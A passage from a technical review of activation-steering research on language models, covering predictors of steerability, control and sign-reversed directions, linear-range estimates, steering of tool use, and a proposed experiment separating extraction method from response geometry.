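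Braun found that even poorly steerable datasets separated completely along directions from trained classifiers. This is weak evidence that the behaviour is present and that the mean difference misses it, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations the classifiers learned from. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, and with more dimensions than activations, a linear classifier can separate almost any labels, even random ones.

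### Other models and free text

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this work to 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. It correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall and at 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. Directional agreement was almost as good, while more complex measures of the activations' shape did worse.

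The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer, so the ratio does more than distinguish easy datasets from hard ones. But unless the vectors are rescaled to the same length, a longer mean difference increases both the steerability slope and the signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing the slope by the vector's length would show how much of the correlation remains without this effect.

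Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations with a known concept direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction, so a higher ratio generally meant that the mean difference was closer to the true direction. This may explain why the ratio predicts steerability, but the experiment did not test steering because the artificial data had no model output. They acknowledge that their results are correlational and that a third factor could influence both separation and steerability.

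Bas and Novak found no such relationship for 50 behaviours in free text. The correlation between separation and the trait score was −0.045 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.32 to 0.24), which rules out a strong positive relationship for their measure of separation. But in one place they describe that measure as a difference in activations, and in another as a difference in trait expression. Neither version accounts for variation within the groups, and a vector from a few noisy examples can have a large raw difference. In their experiments, using more examples reduced the difference in activations while steering improved. The conflict may therefore come from the measure as well as from the switch to free text.

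### When is a single direction cheap to tune?

A concept may also seem unsteerable because researchers tried the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful direction often exists but can take a lot of searching to find. They tested 20 concepts on three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and scored the models' free-text responses for both the concept and coherence. On Gemma 3 27B, the best setting for sycophancy scored 84.8 out of 100, against an average of 77.6 for prompting. Steering towards "evil" scored 79.8, below the 85.6 for prompting.

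One way to narrow the search is to measure how well the activation differences agree at the last token of the prompt and try only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. This reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no change in the best score found. But it noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

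Agreement is therefore useful for choosing layers, but the experiment does not show that it makes them steerable. Robertson and colleagues compared the restricted search with a search over all layers. On Gemma 3 27B, the best layer for at least half of the concepts was between 28 and 33, near the middle of the model, so searching a fixed band there might also have saved many trials.

Some concepts remained hard to steer even with a good search. Granularity, a measure meant to explain this, is the average cosine between differences from the same question, divided by the average over all pairs of differences. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.4, the granularity is 2, which suggests that the concept's direction changes from question to question. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score and 0.44 with the number of trials. It accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in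 each, so it is a weak guide to any one concept.

Granularity also depends on how the instructions are worded. On Gemma 3 27B, half of the concepts had a granularity below 1, so differences from the same question agreed less than differences in general. This can happen because differences from the same question never share an instruction, while those from separate questions may.

Robertson and colleagues also tried to improve the vectors for eight concepts by giving less weight to inconsistent instructions. This changed the average score by only 0.1 points, but the new vectors were nearly identical to the originals (cosines above 0.99), so the experiment hardly tested whether disagreement causes poor steering. A better test would be to steer each question along its own direction.

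### Crowded features

For sparse autoencoders, one predictor can be computed without activations. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how crowded each feature is by averaging the cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest feature directions. It then found the smallest steering strength at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

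Crowded features generally needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, while in Llama-3.1-8B the strongest correlation for either of two crowding measures was −0.27. The correlation disappeared near the end of Gemma-2-2B, and crowding did not predict required strength among the Qwen3-8B features that reached the threshold. Regression models using crowding and related measures explained almost none of the variation in required strength among new features, so crowding can help rank features but not set the steering strength.

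Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along a crowded feature also activates its neighbours, which helps if they promote refusal too. Easily steered features did have neighbours about 3.4 times as well aligned with refusal. But Khan and colleagues defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they had selected for their connection to refusal, so a feature surrounded by others from that set would automatically appear well aligned. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the part of a feature's direction that it shares with its neighbours and checking whether steering then requires more strength. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, which could be worse for crowded features if their neighbours affect other behaviours.

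## Which experiments tell the explanations apart?

The later layers receive only h + αv, so the method used to find v, such as a mean difference or a probe, can affect steering only through v itself. But the output's slope and curvature along v vary with the vector and the input, and they help determine the effect of steering. When a probe's weights steer worse than the mean difference, these differences in slope and curvature may be the reason.

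This makes comparisons between methods hard to interpret. Suppose one method's vector has a slope of 2 and a curvature of −1, and another's has a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of −4. At a strength of 0.2, the first has an effect of 0.38 and the second 0.02. The first method steers better, but we can't tell from these effects alone how much of its advantage comes from the slope and how much from the curvature.

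A more useful experiment would test whether a few measurable quantities, such as slope and curvature, capture everything about a vector that matters for steering. If so, two vectors with the same values should steer equally well, even if different methods produced them. Otherwise, knowing the method should still help predict how well a vector steers once these values are known.

### What an experiment can hold fixed

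| Held fixed | Varied | What a difference can show | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Strength and sign | Where the response stops being proportional, levels off or reverses | Whether another direction would work better |
| Size of the push | Direction | The direction matters, not only the vector's length | Whether slope, curvature or side effects are responsible |
| Side effect | Direction | One direction changes the behaviour more for the same disturbance | Whether slope or curvature is responsible |
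| Endpoints | Path between them | The points along the way matter | Whether the endpoints are good targets |
| Patch | Formula that estimates its effect | How much error comes from ignoring curvature | Why a particular steering direction fails |

Zhang and Wang's corrections to attribution patching keep the patch fixed, so they test response geometry without involving a choice of direction. The experiments on days and months keep the endpoints fixed. Removing sharp directions barely changes the steering direction and reduces the curvature along it, but it also changes the slope. Billa's profile compares layers, so the activations, the vector and the remaining computation all change together.

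### Equal length and equal side effects

Length is the easiest property to match. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models between languages, compares mean-difference and principal-component directions at similar push lengths relative to the activation. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker steered, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A push of length one is therefore about 10% of a typical activation in Llama and 0.0025% in Gemma.

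Two pushes of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show this with two approximations for a small push of strength c along v:

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c(v·∇s)

Here κ is the average KL divergence on neutral prompts, F is the Fisher metric that FishBack also uses, and s is a score for the behaviour. Solving the first equation for c and substituting it into the second gives

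Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Suppose two directions both have a slope of 1, but vᵀFv is 1 for the first and 9 for the second. Pushes of equal length change the behaviour equally, so a comparison at equal length would rate the directions as equally good, even though the second causes nine times the KL divergence. If the comparison instead holds side effects equal, as measured by KL divergence, the second push can be only a third as long. It then changes the behaviour a third as much, so this comparison would favour the first direction.

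Repeating a comparison at several levels of side effect also helps to separate slope from curvature. Sadeghi and Becker reread their steering curves at KL divergences from a quarter of the original value to four times that value, roughly a fourfold range in push length. On truthfulness, the direction near the best probe never had more than 27% of the mean difference's effect in Llama and Qwen. This result fits a difference in slope better, because the gap should have narrowed with smaller pushes if curvature were the main reason for the probe's weakness.

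### Random and shuffled directions

Control directions test whether steering works because of the vector's direction or because any disturbance to the model would have the same effect. Raj compared the mean difference with random directions of the same length, directions computed from the same examples after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, and random directions rescaled to cause the same KL divergence on prompts about other behaviours. Each kind of control had an average effect close to zero, far below that of the mean difference.

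This is good evidence that the direction matters, but symmetry accounts for part of the near-zero averages. Random swapping is as likely to produce a vector as its opposite, so the linear effects cancel on average even if each shuffled vector steers strongly. For example, three pairs with activation differences of (4, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 1) have a mean difference of (2, 1). Swapping the labels of the first pair gives a control vector of about (−0.67, −0.33), which points in exactly the opposite direction to the vector being tested.

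Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with the mean difference and with 960 control directions: 320 random ones, 320 combinations of the eight directions in which activations varied most, and 320 computed from shuffled labels. They scaled each direction to cause a KL divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the mean difference. More training pairs would not necessarily reduce this overlap, because a shuffled direction's component along the mean difference and its length both shrink with the square root of the number of pairs.

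The mean difference had a larger effect than any of the 640 directions of the first two kinds, but a smaller effect than four of the shuffled directions. All four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the mean difference, so they are poor evidence that an unrelated direction can steer equally well.

### Reversing the sign

Steering with a vector and then with its negative separates linear effects from quadratic ones, because only the linear effect changes sign. If E(α) is the effect at strength α, the part that changes sign is ½[E(α) − E(−α)], and the part that stays the same is ½[E(α) + E(−α)]. The part that changes sign also includes cubic terms, so it may not be proportional to strength.

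In Luo and colleagues' experiment, adding the mean difference vector raised the logit difference by 4.23, and adding its negative lowered it by 3.90. The part of the effect that changes sign when the vector does is therefore 4.07, and the part that keeps its sign is only 0.17, so quadratic curvature contributes little along this direction at this strength.

The random directions raised the logit difference by 1.12 on average. Since they are as likely to point one way as the other, their linear effects should cancel, so most of this average must come from curvature or higher even-order terms. The same calculation works approximately for groups of control directions with opposite cosines to the mean difference:

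| Cosine | Effect at positive cosine | Effect at negative cosine | Part that reverses | Part that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | −0.70 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 4.13 | −3.40 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The reversing part is 15%, 53% and 93% of its full value at the first three cosines, which is roughly proportional to the cosine, as expected for a linear response. The other part is much larger for poorly aligned directions. This may be why directions with a cosine of only 0.30 produced 73% of the mean difference's effect.

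One possible cause is that poorly aligned directions need longer pushes to reach the same KL divergence. Another is that any disturbance might weaken an initial preference for sycophantic answers. The groups contain different mixtures of control directions and are not exact opposites. The data come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

Reversing the sign also tests the claim that sharp directions are noise. Azizi and colleagues steered Llama with the negative of the sharp component, hoping to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. Llama refused all 100, more than it did without steering. In their single-token tests, the positive sharp component had moved every input away from refusal. On Llama, the component looks more like a consistent direction with the wrong sign than like noise, although the two tests used different layers. With the negative component, Qwen fully complied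 with only 2% of requests and gave incoherent partial answers to 40%, which fits the noise explanation better.

Reversing the steering direction can also show whether a change in other abilities comes from the direction itself or from disturbing the model at all. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering improved unrelated abilities. When they reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses. If small disturbances were helpful in general, the gains would have appeared in both directions.

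### Predicted and measured linear ranges

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a forum study by Young, tests the linear-range formula directly. It covers eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters: three Qwen2.5 models, Gemma-2-2B, two Pythia models and two Mamba models, which are not transformers. Young used 120 inputs per model, seven methods for finding directions, and random directions as a baseline. For each direction and input, the study compares the calculated range with the largest push at which the measured response was still roughly linear.

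Predicted and measured ranges had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model, counting only cases where both ranges were clear enough to measure. If these are Pearson correlations, the formula accounts for 24% to 64% of the variation in the measured range. That is useful for a formula that uses only derivatives at the starting point, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

At a steering strength of 1, linearity failed on a median of 92% of inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with rates ranging from 52% to 100%. When Young included data from all eight models, the median was 89.2% and the lowest rate was 38.8%. These rates are for the study's own vectors, and the same strength could give very different rates with vectors scaled another way.

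Young also tested attribution patching in three model families. At a strength of 1, it captured only 23% to 47% of the measured effect in every combination of model and layer with a clear enough signal. Young argues that steering and attribution patching both fail because the response is not linear. The result is consistent with that argument, but a stronger test would check whether attribution patching is least accurate where the linear range is shortest.

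### Does the linear range help to choose a strength?

The calculated linear range did not help in an unlearning test, where the goal was to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its general abilities above a minimum. The standard method pushes along ten directions at one fixed strength. Young replaced this strength with the calculated range and tried several tolerances. At every tolerance, the new method removed less dangerous knowledge and reduced general abilities below the minimum.

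The fixed steering strength that worked was 3.1 times the linear range at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next larger strengths, at 25 to 430 times the range, damaged general abilities too much. Steering can therefore succeed well outside the linear range, and staying inside the range does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

The results were better when Young steered a chat model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 15 prompts for each trait. Language models compared the answers steered at the calculated strength with those steered at the largest fixed strength. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the calculated strength better on both effect and coherence for 37 of the 45 prompts. The number was 29 when the steered Qwen model judged its own answers, and 21 when a small Mistral model was the judge.

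The count therefore depends heavily on the judge. The 21 wins do not mean that the fixed strength was better on the other 24 prompts, because each method could have won on one measure. The largest fixed strength is also a weak baseline if it pushes the model too far. A comparison with a fixed strength tuned on separate prompts would show whether adjusting the push for each direction and input helps.

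### Is the method for finding the direction irrelevant?

Young argues that the linear range depends on a direction's geometry, not on how a researcher found the direction. This is true by construction for the calculated range, but experiments are needed to test whether it also holds for the measured range.

In the study, some methods produced vectors within the linear range much more often than others, so the choice of method matters in practice. Young reports this difference as an open question. It is consistent with the geometric explanation, since those methods may find vectors with lower curvature relative to their slope. A researcher choosing a method would still want to know which methods do so.

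A correlation across all methods is weak evidence that the derivatives capture everything relevant. Suppose one method's vectors all have measured ranges near 0.1 and another's near 1. A formula that only distinguished these two groups could correlate strongly with the measured ranges, even if it could not rank the vectors within either group. A more informative analysis would compare vectors with the same calculated range and test whether their measured ranges still differed by method.

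It is also unclear how much the curvature terms add. On Gemma, the full set of derivatives predicted the measured range meaningfully better than slope alone. Pythia and Mamba had too few examples for each combination of model, layer and method to show the same gain. Young excluded another architecture, RWKV-7, because its estimated curvatures and third derivatives were about a thousand times larger than expected. The discrepancy probably comes from how RWKV-7's software computes gradients.

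### Tool use in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) compared several extraction methods on both separation and control. They steered models that solve problems in steps and begin each step with a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code". The steering vector was the average activation at "Reasoning" headings minus the average at headings for a tool. Adding this vector when the model was about to write a heading made the model use the tool less.

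In Llama-3.1-70B, activations at tool headings were almost perpendicular to this vector. The chosen layer may not have represented heading type linearly, or the mean difference may not have captured the representation well. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers tested other directions at layer 45, each scaled to the length of the mean difference. "Separation" is the chance that a direction correctly ranks a random pair of "Reasoning" and "Code" headings. The last two columns come from 200 new mathematics problems.

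| Direction | Separation | Tool calls per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 94.5% | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Mean difference adjusted for variance | 96.1% | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Linear probe | 100.0% | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Random direction | 61.4% | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 63.1% | 1.755 | 73.5% |

The probe's perfect separation shows that the layer contains linearly readable information about the type of heading. But the direction that read this information best steered poorly. Relative to the random direction, the probe reduced tool calls by only 31% as much as the mean difference did. The variance-adjusted direction, which is a step from the mean difference towards a probe, fell between them on both measures. This matches the pattern Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment.

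The vectors had equal lengths, so the probe's worse result cannot be due simply to a shorter vector, as it could be in Im and Li's comparison. But Chen and colleagues did not match side effects, slopes or curvatures, and they give no cosines between the directions. The probe may have had a smaller slope, and the experiment cannot show whether its curvature also mattered.

The comparison also favours the mean difference somewhat, because the researchers chose the layer using that method. The effect sizes may depend on the set-up too. In the main experiment on the same model, steering with the mean difference left 0.82 tool calls per mathematics problem, compared with 0.235 here. The comparison has no figure for the unsteered model, so the random directions are the best available reference.

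### What does a direction control?

A vector can have a large, proportional effect on a test and still control something other than the intended concept. One way to check is to apply the same vector at the same strength while changing how the test expresses the answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms with answers labelled A, B and C, then reassigned the labels. Steering mostly favoured the label's original place in the sequence over the answer's meaning, even when they replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers.

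The steering vector's component along a small set of directions to which the output was especially sensitive had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of this effect. This supports Azizi and colleagues' suggestion that sensitive directions can carry surface features such as the answer format, and shows that a large effect from a sensitive component is not necessarily noise. The result varied between datasets, and on another set of questions about social judgments, steering favoured the answers' meaning.

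Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B. A vector built from "Code" headings still removed 63.9% of tool calls when the model had to write its actions in a format without headings, so the vector did more than suppress the word "Code". But a vector built from the second format removed only 15.5% of tool calls in the original format.

Luo and colleagues tested whether their anti-sycophancy vectors made models more truthful or more likely to disagree. They wrote 64 pairs of prompts, with the user wrong in one prompt and right in the other. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it lowered that score when the user was right, which is what a general tendency to contradict users would produce.

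Replacing an activation with a natural one can also help show whether the model uses the information a probe reads. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested this on models that reason step by step. Swapping in an activation from another context often changed which answer the model mentioned next, while random noise of the same length had almost no effect.

Steering along the probe's gradient failed a check the researchers had set in advance, so they drew no conclusion from it. They note that even a reliable difference between the two methods could arise because the information has a nonlinear form, because the probe misses part of it, or because steering moves activations outside their natural region.

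### A crossed experiment

To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to vary the extraction method and the local geometry independently. It would compare vectors that come from different methods but have the same slope, curvature, length and side effects, and vectors that come from the same method but differ in only one of these properties. None of the comparisons above matches the vectors on all four properties.

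Changing the steering strength cannot produce these matches on its own. Doubling a vector doubles its slope and length and quadruples its curvature and, for small pushes, its KL divergence. Two vectors matched on one property will usually differ on the others. However, activation space has thousands of dimensions, so researchers can change a vector's curvature without changing its slope by adding a component w that is perpendicular to the gradient. With H as the Hessian, the curvature changes by

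2vᵀHw + wᵀHw

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, the output measure is x + xy, and steering starts at (0, 0). The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length and the same slope of 1, but their curvatures are 2 and −2. If the next-token probabilities are equally sensitive to both numbers and the two sensitivities do not interact, small pushes along the vectors also cause the same KL divergence. At a strength of 0.5, the first vector raises the measure by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, a difference due entirely to curvature.

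In a real model, researchers could build many vectors with each method by resampling the training examples, then adjust them until they matched. The adjustments would need to be small, because a heavily altered probe direction would no longer represent the method that produced it. The continuous family of directions between a probe and the mean difference would provide useful intermediate cases.

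The matching would also need to hold for each input, or at least across the whole distribution of inputs, because equal average slopes can hide anti-steering. Researchers could measure slopes and curvatures on the test prompts without looking at the steered answers, then steer at several positive and negative strengths and record the resulting logit differences.

If vectors from different methods then behaved alike, while vectors with different curvatures did not, that would strongly support response geometry as the explanation. If the method still made a difference after matching, the four properties would leave out something important, possibly changes in the response beyond the starting point, the distance from natural activations or effects on later tokens. If neither method nor curvature mattered once the slopes were equal, most steering failures would come from choosing directions with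 the wrong slope.

Some methods might produce no vectors with matching slopes. For example, if every probe direction had a much smaller slope than every mean difference, researchers could not compare the two methods at equal slopes without fundamentally changing one of them. The experiment would then apply only to methods whose slopes overlap, but the lack of overlap would show that the choice of method largely determines the slope. Repeating the experiment at several layers would show whether the same explanation holds where a probe can decode the concept but the output matrix cannot.
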